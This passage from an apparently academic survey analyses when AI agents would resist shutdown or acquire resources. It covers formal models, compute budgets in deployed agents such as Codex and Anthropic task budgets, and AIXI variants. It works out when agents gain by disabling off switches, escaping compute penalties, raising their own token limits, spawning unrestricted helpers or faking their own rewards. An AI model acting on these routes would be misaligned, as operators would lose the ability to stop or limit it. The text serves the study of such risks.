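Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result, including that the agent learns a goal during training, that rewards can't be negative, and that every compatible goal is equally likely. The last assumption is the hardest to accept. In CoinRun, an agent learned a goal its developers did not intend, but that goal was still simple and closely matched its training, whereas a random shuffle would usually scatter rewards among unrelated states. The theorem shows that training does not rule out goals that favour staying on, but gives a poor estimate of how likely an agent is to learn one.

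### Departing from a default

All the imperfect choosers in the table treat the outcomes alike before looking at the scores, but real agents often favour some outcomes out of habit. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a chooser that starts with a default and departs from it only as far as its resources allow.

The default is a set of probabilities, p₀, for what the agent would do without further processing. Ortega and Braun assume that the amount of resources used to make an event certain depends only on its probability, that the amounts used in successive steps add up, and that less likely events require more resources. They prove that the amount must then be proportional to −log p, where p is the event's original probability. For example, making a one-in-four event certain takes twice as much as making a one-in-two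 event certain.

The agent chooses its new probabilities, p, to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

The first term is the expected utility of its choice. The second is the information cost, which grows as the agent moves further from its default. The number β, which we can call precision, measures how cheaply the agent can process information. The best choice of probabilities is

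p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a precision of 0, the agent follows its default. As precision rises without limit, it becomes a perfect maximiser, as *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) had already shown for the case where resource costs are negligible. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses the same measure of information cost in a model of decisions in markets.

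The following predictions are derived from Ortega and Braun's work, which does not discuss shutdown. Suppose an agent can comply with a shutdown or resist it, and resisting has a utility advantage of 1. The table gives the chance that it resists for two defaults.

| Precision | Default chance of resisting 5% | Default chance of resisting 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
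| 3 | 51% | 2% |
| 5 | 89% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% |

The agent with a 5 per cent default and a precision of 3 resists 51 per cent of the time. This gives it an expected utility of 0.51 and an information cost of 0.29, for a net utility of 0.22. Sticking to its default would give it only 0.05. Resisting every time would give it a utility of 1, but the information cost would be almost exactly 1. The agent therefore complies about half the time, even though it would be better off resisting if processing information had no cost.

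A strong default of complying makes resistance less likely but does not prevent it. Only about 2.3 more units of precision are needed to offset each tenfold reduction in the default chance of resisting. Higher stakes have the same effect as more precision, because the formula multiplies the two. In the ten-step example, protection was worth 1.7 more than working, so an agent with a 5 per cent default and a precision of 1 would protect itself 22 per cent of the time. With 100 steps left, effective protection was worth 28.7 more, and the same agent would almost certainly protect itself, even if its default chance were one in a million. If the default chance is exactly zero, no amount of precision will make the agent resist.

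A skewed default also breaks the symmetry that the counting argument relies on. If the default gives every option the same probability, Ortega and Braun's formula is the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1/β. Swapping the scores for chess and being off then also swaps how often the robot picks them. If the default strongly favours being off, it still does so after the scores are swapped, so the robot's choice frequencies don't simply swap with them.

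For example, suppose the robot's default is to switch itself off 95 per cent of the time and to choose chess or sweeping 2.5 per cent of the time each. Its goal gives the three outcomes scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. When precision is below about 3.5, the robot is more likely to be off than on for all six. Between about 3.5 and 7.3, it is more likely to stay on for the two goals that give being off the lowest score. Above 7.3, it is more likely to stay on for four of the six, as in the original result. The two-thirds result therefore holds for this robot only when processing takes few enough resources, or the stakes are high enough, to overcome its default.

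Turner and Tadepalli's result covers only quantilizers that draw from a uniform list. A quantilizer that draws from a list weighted by its default can make an action only so much more likely, whereas Ortega and Braun's agent has no such limit. If the quantilizer takes the top 10 per cent, an action can become at most ten times as likely as it was by default. An agent with a 0.1 per cent default chance of resisting would then resist at most 1 per cent of the time, however much it stood to gain.

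The default could also favour staying on. An agent that usually finishes what it starts might carry on 95 per cent of the time without further processing. With a precision of 1 and a utility advantage of 1 for shutting down, it would shut down only 12.5 per cent of the time, because habit would usually keep it running against its own goal.

### Ranking options without knowing the goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how far such results hold outside Markov decision processes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goal is drawn at random. Any given score is equally likely for every outcome, no set of scores is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers at least one outcome to another. He compares the sets of lotteries that the agent could bring about from different positions.

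On this approach, agents usually favour survival. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it is left with a single lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, its options include that lottery and usually others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the larger set of options. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

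Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation. An agent that resists shutdown may not be able to get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing afterwards. For example, if our robot barricades itself in a room, it may lose the option of having its operator calmly switch it off and install a better player. Each option then offers something the other doesn't, so which is better depends on what the agent wants.

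Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all such cases without more information about the goal. He describes an agent choosing between two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

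| Agent's goal | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first kind of control, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. We can't say which choice is more likely unless we know how common each type of agent is. Tarsney thinks this matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, since that would help with nearly any goal. A limited agent, surrounded by others who can stop it, rarely has that chance.

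Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He finds that she would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires from changing, or give her more choices later. But he argues that we should not expect her to be more likely than not to favour her own survival. In reply to readers, he points out that an agent's desires can be satisfied after it is gone, and that some agents could want never to have existed.

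The robot example shows why Gallow and Turner can both start with random goals and get different answers. Suppose the robot knows that if it stays on, someone else will toss a coin to decide whether it plays chess or sweeps. Staying on is then worth the average of the two scores. The robot prefers to be off if being off scores 10, prefers to stay on if being off scores 0, and is indifferent if being off scores 5. Staying on has an overall advantage only when the robot expects to make the later choice itself, which is the third of Gallow's biases. An agent that can't foresee its later choices will therefore tend to be closer to Gallow's even odds than to Turner's two thirds.

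Gallow adds that having more options is not always an advantage, because choosing among them takes more deliberation. For an agent whose thinking uses up limited resources, this reduces the value of staying on. He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing, as in the threshold condition.

Gallow's approach has a weakness in that it treats Sia's desires about different worlds as independent. An agent that wants chess games would presumably like most worlds with many chess games, and being on might help it bring about many games. If goals have this structure, even odds may be too low an estimate for agents whose work depends on their staying on. But the structure could also favour shutdown, for example if developers mostly choose goals that are satisfied by finishing a task and stopping. We can't learn which kind of goal is more common from random sampling.

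### From a count to an actual agent

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether counting permutations is informative. Thorstad's first objection is that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the agent could count any of ten kinds of sheep, there would be ten ways to be in Dreamland and two ways to stay out, so five sixths of the permutations would favour Dreamland.

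Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers could avoid the problem by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its choices. The second possibility is more plausible. A defender of the counting argument could answer that an agent is more likely to have goals that distinguish chess from sweeping than goals that distinguish one sheep from another, so we should count only differences that are likely to matter to its goals. This seems right, but it requires knowing which goals are likely, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

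Thorstad's second objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system whose training led it to accept shutdown isn't necessarily lucky to have turned out that way.

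Defenders of the counting results have partial answers. Turner and colleagues say that counting is a reasonable guide only when we have no other information about the rewards. They accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suggest that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage agents to seek power. Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals compatible with training, but they assume that each of these is equally likely, and Thorstad's objection applies to that assumption too. Tarsney presents his results as a description of what to expect from an agent when we know nothing about its goals, and does not claim that real AI systems will have random ones.

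Turner has also become more cautious. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggested that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent is trying to achieve. In many training methods, reward is a signal that adjusts the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not end up pursuing reward in new situations. Turner later wrote that the original paper on optimal policies mistakenly treats reward as the agent's goal, and that the paper with Tadepalli does so to a lesser extent. He still thinks retargetability is informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences.

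On this view, permuting rewards means comparing different training runs instead of different goals for the same agent. The question is then whether an agent would have turned out differently if its developers had rewarded other outcomes. That is easier to test than a claim about all possible goals, but the answer depends on how training works as well as on the number of outcomes. Training may also shape an agent's default behaviour more directly than it shapes the agent's goals. In that case, it would be most useful to measure how often the agent resists shutdown by default, and how quickly that changes when it has more time to think or more to lose.

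## How the kind of compute budget changes the prediction

How much an agent loses by being stopped depends on how much computing it could still do and who controls that amount. The same agent has different reasons to keep running under a fixed allotment of compute, a charge for each unit, a stock it can increase, or a pool it shares with copies of itself.

### Four budgets for one task

We can derive a prediction for each budget by applying the threshold condition to the ten-step example, where giving up one step of work removes a 0.3 risk of shutdown.

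With a fixed allotment, the agent has compute for a set number of steps, and any it hasn't used by the end expires. Continuing gives it only the rest of the allotment, so protection is worthwhile with five or more steps left, as before. The run ends when the compute runs out, much as under a survival constraint, but here no gamble can add more compute. The prediction assumes that only the agent's own work matters to its goal. If a helper program's work also mattered, an agent with two steps left should use one to start a helper that would do five steps' worth of work, since the helper would keep running after the agent's budget ran out.

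If the operator charges for compute, each step deducts an amount k from the agent's score. Protection uses a step's compute too, so with ten steps left the choices are worth

Working: 7.3 × (1 − k)

Protecting: 9 × (1 − k) − k

Protection is worthwhile only if the charge, k, is below about 0.63. At a charge of 0.7, the agent keeps working but accepts the risk of shutdown. At any charge above 1, it does best to stop on its own. Charging is less effective for long tasks. With 100 steps left, the charge must exceed about 0.97 to remove the incentive for protection, and few tasks would be worth doing at that charge. Charging also fails if the agent can protect itself with uncharged compute, since 9 × (1 − k) is larger than 7.3 × (1 − k) whenever k is below 1.

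An agent that can increase its compute has more to lose than its current stock suggests. With four steps left and a fixed allotment, it should work and accept the risk. Now suppose it could later spend one step to obtain 20 more. Being on after the current step is then worth 22 instead of 3, so working yields 16.4 and protecting yields 22. The extra compute need not be certain. Protection is worthwhile if the attempt to get it has more than about a 1 in 15 chance of success. (Extra compute might also improve the agent's decisions, but to see that, the agent needs a model of itself, and Bill Hibbard's argument about this comes later.)

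When copies share a pool of compute, stopping one of them leaves its share for the others. If the others have the same goal and can take over its work at once, the agent loses nothing by being stopped. If a copy would need three steps to catch up, the expected loss is 0.9, and the agent should still accept the risk. If it would need four, the expected loss rises to 1.2, and protection is worthwhile.

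A switch that stops the whole pool reverses this. Suppose four copies have four steps each. No single copy has enough work at risk to justify spending a step on protection. Together they expect to lose 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 steps of work, so one of them should spend a step protecting them all. But if each copy values only its own work, none will.

| Budget | What continuing gives the agent | When protection is worthwhile | What would overturn this |
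|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allotment | The rest of the allotment | At least 5 steps left | A helper that can outlast the allotment |
| Charge per unit | Later earnings minus later charges | Charge below 0.63, with 10 steps left | Protection that uses uncharged compute |
| Compute the agent can increase | Later work, plus the chance to get more compute | Over 1 in 15 chance of 20 more steps, with 4 left | A limit the agent can't move |
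| Pool shared with copies | Only what the copies could not do | Handover takes at least 4 steps, with 10 left | One switch for the whole pool |

### Why an agent takes resources it has no other interest in

The case for expecting agents to increase their resources has a formal version. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, build a model in five steps:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
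2. The agent holds a pool of resources and divides it among the regions at every time step. A resource can be energy or matter, or a technology that makes other actions possible.
3. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources or produce new ones. Halting needs none.
4. A strategy lists every action and allocation up to a final halt. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources that its next actions require.
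5. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total.

Suppose the chess robot can act in two regions, a games room and a garage, and cares only about how many games it plays. It has enough power for ten games. Fetching a battery from the garage uses enough power for one game but provides enough for six. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such an opportunity a "cheap lunch", because it ties up resources only temporarily. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin with.

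The robot can play at most 10 games if it leaves the garage alone, but it can play 15 if it fetches the battery. The state of the garage doesn't affect its score, so its best strategy must include fetching the battery. This is the reasoning behind their Theorem 2, which applies whenever the resources from a region allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Theorem 3 extends it to an agent that cares slightly about the region. If the robot valued an undisturbed garage as much as three games, it would still fetch the battery, because it gains five games by doing so.

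Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which each region is a string of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into a useless X, to get a unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region of eight 0s and 1s, and the other regions contain at least eight 0s, every optimal strategy burns at least seven of the eight symbols. If the agent cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns or changes the rest. Either way, anyone else who wanted a particular pattern in that region is unlikely to get it.

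They conclude that a powerful agent would not leave people alone just because more energy is available in space. It would take energy from both sources unless gathering from the second used more than it returned. But the model lets the agent act in every region at once, so work in one place never delays work in another. A limited agent may have to choose where to work. If it can gather three units a step in one place and one unit a step in another, and neither source runs out before the agent stops, it will never visit the poorer one. The model also scores only the final state, so it doesn't penalize delay.

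The prediction also depends on the assumptions that the agent finds the best feasible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare to near-omniscience, and that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. They say that the model can't be used to determine when a particular bounded agent would start to behave like this, though they expect a sufficiently powerful one to do so if it could work out how. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. One could add a state in which the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect, but they regard this as ad hoc.

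A hard cap on the power the robot can use changes the result. With a cap of ten games' worth of power, the battery no longer improves the best score, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. The weaker Theorem 1 still allows the robot to fetch the battery, since doing so does no harm in the model. If fetching it did any lasting harm, the robot would leave it. With a cap of 12 games' worth, the robot would fetch the battery and play two more games. The cap changes the result only if the robot can't remove it. If the cap is a device in the garage that the robot can disconnect, disconnecting it is another way of getting resources, and the theorem applies to that too.

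Limited agents may be able to get more compute by asking for it rather than taking it. In the model, an agent trades with people only as long as trading gains it more than taking would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be easier for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent whose operator grants more compute for good work has a reason to keep running, but also a reason not to block the off switch, since that would lose the operator's trust.

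### Whether limits make an agent mild

An agent with a modest goal may keep going after it has done its job. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could keep testing them and gather more resources for further tests. Each test helps less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if testing has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility.

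The last condition is important. Suppose success scores 1, there is initially a 1 per cent chance of an undetected mistake, and each test halves that chance. The first test adds 0.005 to the expected score, and the second adds 0.0025. If running a test lowers the score by 0.001, the agent runs three and stops. If the penalty is a thousandth as large, the agent still runs only 13. A small penalty therefore ends the testing quickly, whereas an agent with a fixed allotment of compute and no penalty for using it may as well use it all.

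Even an agent that keeps testing has little reason to protect itself. All the remaining tests together can add at most 0.01, so removing a 0.3 risk of being switched off is worth at most 0.003. Bostrom's example is a good argument that an agent with modest goals might not stop, but a much weaker argument that it would give up anything substantial to keep going.

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment proposes deliberately penalizing an agent for the computation it uses. An embedded agent is modelled as part of its environment, which runs it and can change or end it. Its thinking is a physical process in that environment, so designers can give it a goal that rewards thinking less. The hope is that the agent will then settle for a good enough plan instead of searching for an extreme one.

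Kinniment illustrates this with a slot machine that prints tickets worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and can cash in only the best. If the best so far is worth b, another ticket adds (1 − b)² / 2 on average, so the player should stop once

b > 1 − √(2c)

If tickets cost 0.02 each, the player stops at the first one worth more than 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If they cost 0.005, the player waits for one worth more than 0.9. In both cases the player is maximising expected winnings, but behaves like someone with a fixed standard of what is good enough.

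The ticket example can be extended to shutdown by treating each ticket as a plan. Suppose the best 0.1 per cent of plans all disable the off switch. An agent that loses 0.02 points for each plan it considers will choose such a plan 0.5 per cent of the time. An agent that can consider up to 1,000 plans without losing points will consider them all and choose such a plan 63 per cent of the time. Limits make an agent less likely to choose drastic options here if they end the search before it reaches them. They don't help much when those options are easy to find. If one plan in ten disables the switch and all of those score above 0.8, the agent that loses points for each plan will choose such a plan half the time.

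Kinniment also expects some agents to switch themselves off, as metareasoning predicts for an agent that no longer gains from thinking. An agent solving steadily harder puzzles might stop partway, or give up at once if the first ones are too hard. In practice, a penalty on computation would probably apply to carrying out a plan as well as choosing it, which would favour simple plans. Simple plans, such as cutting a cable, can still be harmful.

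The main difficulty is measuring an agent's computation well, because the agent might move it somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. Kinniment accepts that this plan would be attractive to the agent, but suggests that even a poor measure offers some protection, because the agent is penalised for searching until it escapes and may settle for something else first. This protection weakens over time. If the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping at each decision, it has a 39 per cent chance of escaping within 100 decisions and a 99 per cent chance within 1,000. Even a partial escape reduces the penalty for further searching, so the agent's behaviour could change suddenly from mild to extreme. Limiting the number of decisions would help, which is a reason to combine a penalty with a fixed allotment.

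Readers of the post pointed out that an agent that wants only its own thinking to be efficient could build a second agent without that restriction. They also objected that a penalty on time or energy leaves other resources uncounted. An agent penalized only for time could use a thousand processors for an hour, and one penalized only for energy could run slowly for years, which would give it more reason to protect itself during that time. One reader suggested instead penalizing the use of negentropy, which is roughly the usable order that physical processes run down. This would cover every kind of computing, wherever the agent did it. But nobody has a practical way to measure negentropy use, and the penalty would discourage useful work as much as excessive thinking.

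### The budgets of deployed agents in 2026

Operating systems have always limited programs from the outside. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that termination is an event for an ordinary program, "never a decision to be weighed". Developers now tell some AI agents how much of their budget remains, which gives those agents the foresight the classic argument requires.

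Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for everything a model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning and the tool results it receives. The minimum allowance is 20,000 tokens. The model sees a running countdown, which should help it finish in an orderly way. The allowance is advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than completing the action. A separate setting enforces a maximum on the output of each request. A new user message normally starts a fresh budget, so this is a fixed allotment that a person can renew.

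A spending cap can cover a whole session, including the work of any subagents. In *Budgets* (2026), Avilla demonstrates one on an Anthropic agent that writes a market report, with instructions to keep researching until it is confident that the report is complete. Avilla set the cap at 10 cents. The session paused at 12 cents because the system checks the total only between requests. The agent had not yet written anything. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. Its instructions could have led to the endless checking that Bostrom describes, but it stopped with most of its budget unspent. This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often agents do this.

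The pause also affects the prediction, because the session keeps its files and conversation. Expecting someone to resume the work has the same effect as expecting a successor. In the ten-step example, an agent that puts the chance of resumption above about 63 per cent should not give up a step to prevent the pause.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar limits. Since April 2026, it has been able to keep working until it judges that it has reached a goal or runs out of tokens (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Vaughan's *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026) describes a budget that the main agent shares with its sub-agents. An example in Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026) allows 500,000 tokens, with a reminder to the agent every 50,000. When the tokens run out, Codex saves its state and pauses. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*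 recommends keeping the plan and current status in files that the agent can return to. These files also make it easier for another run to take over, so less is lost if the first one stops.

A context limit restricts an agent's working memory more than the length of its run. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing a response, and Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens, depending on the model. For long-running agents, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. If this made each step worth 30 per cent less than the one before, the ten-step example would have an effective discount factor of 0.7, and protection would not be worthwhile. A fresh copy with good notes might even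 do the remaining work better.

Some limits depend on the calendar, such as weekly quotas and model retirement dates. Vaughan reports that a 12-hour Codex run can use more than 70 per cent of a subscriber's weekly quota. When developers retire a model, the work of every copy ends at the same time. A retirement date months away makes no difference to a run that will finish tonight, unless the agent's goal extends beyond that run.

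| Limit | Kind of budget | Who or what can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic task budget | Fixed allotment, advisory | The user, with a new message |
| Context window | Fixed allotment of working memory | Compaction |
| Anthropic session spending cap | Fixed allotment, shared with subagents | The operator |
| Codex token budget | Fixed allotment, shared with sub-agents | The user, in the settings |
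| Weekly quota | Fixed allotment, shared by a subscriber's runs | The start of a new week |
| Model retirement | Fixed end date for all copies | The developer |

None of these is a charge in the sense of the first table. Customers pay for tokens, but the agent's goal need not take that payment into account. Training that penalises long reasoning comes closer to a charge, but the penalty applies before deployment.

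By default, none of these limits lets the agent get itself more compute, but small changes to the set-up could. The Codex budget is a few lines of configuration, so an agent with permission to edit them could raise its own limit. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to raise the cap on a paused session. If that program granted whatever the agent asked for, the agent could in effect increase its fixed allotment, and it would have more reason to protect itself.

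## How idealised learning agents represent their own end

An agent that can edit its own token limit is part of the computer system it acts on. AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of a learning agent, leaves this out. It can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, but it cannot represent the machine it runs on. Researchers have used AIXI and its variants to study how an agent with unlimited computing power would come to expect its own end, and whether it would try to prevent it.

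### AIXI and its missing computer

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It begins with every program that could be producing its percepts and gives each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. A program that takes 10 bits to describe starts with eight times the weight of one that takes 13. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that percept. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, averaged over all the programs by weight.

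No computer can run AIXI, because the exact calculation would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce another output. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AIXI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that begins with human-level systems. Programmers have built computable approximations of it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) suggests that AIXI is an idealised version of large neural networks, which share its bias towards simple explanations.

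AIXI is a dualist agent, meaning it is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such agents as made of "a different sort of stuff" from the world they act on, which they can interact with only in fixed ways. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player makes decisions.

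AIXI in its usual form can't represent its own code, for two reasons. First, its actions enter each hypothesis as an input from outside, so no hypothesis describes where they come from. A hypothesis can describe a computer standing in a room, but it can't represent the agent's future choices as depending on that computer. Second, AIXI is too complex for its own hypotheses to describe. Their probabilities can all be approximated from below by a program (they are "lower semicomputable"), but AIXI is not lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI would therefore fall outside everything AIXI considers possible. The same is true of an environment that contains AIXI itself. Giving a system more power to reason about itself is not a simple remedy, because too much of that power quickly leads to inconsistency, as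 Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*.

The online essay *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" as a sign of this dualism. Critics often imagine a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The robot may well have learned that anvils crush computers, but it can't represent that crushing its own would end its ability to choose.

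### A reward-seeker that only tries to survive

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes two changes to an agent modelled on AIXI. The first is to add a "delusion box", a device that can alter the agent's percepts before they reach it. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the input from the real environment.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not before, where r is the reward per step it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5 per step without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

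Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite that code at each step. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can now lose its ability to pursue its goal, which they call mortality.

They compare this agent with a "survival agent", which scores 1 for every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Continuing is its only goal, so it is a pure case of terminal self-continuation. The comparison has four steps:

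1. While its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1.
2. If the environment replaces the code, the new program sets the box to report 0.
3. The agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is the original, which is how the survival agent scores.
4. Both agents count the same number of future steps, so the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other.

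Giving the box to the agent in the ten-step example changes the threshold condition. The agent now earns 1 per step whatever it does in the outside world, so it no longer gives up any reward by using a step to protect itself. With ten steps left, protecting yields 10 and working yields 7.3. With two steps left, protecting still yields more (2 versus 1.7), whereas without the box the agent stopped protecting itself once it had four steps left.

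The argument needs some special assumptions. The only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. The agent can falsify its reward while still seeing everything else, including the true reward, so using the box doesn't stop it from noticing threats. The equivalence also assumes that the agent already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they present their results as "statements" and "arguments", not theorems and proofs.

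The most important detail is the simpleton, the program that replaces the agent. Suppose it also set the box to report 1. The reward-seeking agent would then lose nothing by being replaced, because it values future rewards whichever program is running, but the survival agent would still object. As with the offer to replace the chess robot, instrumental and terminal self-continuation lead to different responses once something else can do the agent's job.

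Ring and Orseau also consider agents with other goals:

| Agent | What it scores for | Use of the box | Once its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward received | Reports the maximum reward | Acts like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Observing its goal achieved, once | Fakes the observations it needs | Looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction | Produces a stream that is easy to predict | Acts much like the survival agent, but the box blinds it |
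| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Avoids constant use | Protects itself so that it can keep learning |

The goal-seeking agent's score halves with each step it takes, so it can gain by using the box to fake reaching its goal if that is faster than reaching it. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 0.8 per cent chance that the box exists. It can score only once, so it needs to survive only until the faked observations are complete. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

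The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it needs information about the outside world to avoid threats, but that information is difficult to predict and so lowers its score. The box lets it predict perfectly but hides any approaching danger.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box, since it can't learn about the outside world from its own program. It still needs intact code to choose informative actions, but survival alone doesn't raise its score. Protecting its code therefore involves a trade-off again, because time spent on safety may reduce how much it learns. The survival agent has no such reason to investigate, so if it comes to believe that some action will delete its code for a step, it will never try that action again, even if the danger has since passed.

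Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it doesn't deceive itself. This doesn't settle whether people could switch it off, since an agent that seeks knowledge of the real world also has a reason to keep itself running.

### When the percepts may stop

Although AIXI can't represent its own code, it can expect its percepts to stop. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might give a 60 per cent chance of seeing a light and a 30 per cent chance of seeing darkness. The missing 10 per cent can be read as the chance that no percept follows. These gaps arise because some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance.

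Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 10 per cent as the chance that the agent dies at that step. In their definition, an agent dies when the environment produces no further percept. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so without one it can't act again. The chance of death after action a is

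L(a) = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts

If death means that an agent's history stops, an agent that maximises expected reward provably treats death exactly like entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Its value calculation adds up rewards only over histories that continue, so it counts no reward after death. AIXI therefore values its own end at 0 (V_off = 0), although its definition includes neither that value nor an explicit concept of death.

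Martin and colleagues first apply this to an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative and at least one action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If rewards are negative, it seeks certain death, as in the shutdown model described earlier. The rewards must be below zero because an agent that could live on with rewards of exactly 0 would have no reason to prefer dying to living.

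These theorems cover only certain death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a smaller risk. An agent chooses repeatedly between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the run before it pays. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

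1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

Always choosing the risky action is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 0.67

The agent therefore chooses the safe action. Now suppose the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, so that the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. The safe action is now worth −2 and the risky one −0.33, so the agent takes the risk. In an ordinary decision process, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, but here it does because death is still worth 0. If the designer also subtracted 3 from the reward for every step after death, the values would be −2 and −2.33, and the agent would choose the safe action again.

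The preference can reverse even when both rewards stay positive. Subtracting k from each reward makes the safe action worth 1 − k and the risky one (2 − k) / 3, so the agent prefers the risky action whenever k is more than 0.5. With k = 0.6, for example, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4. An agent that would never choose certain death may therefore still accept a 50 per cent chance of death at every step.

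Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself further. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. An agent that seeks its own shutdown may also damage something else if that is the quickest way to get people to shut it down.

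### Why survivors conclude that they are safe

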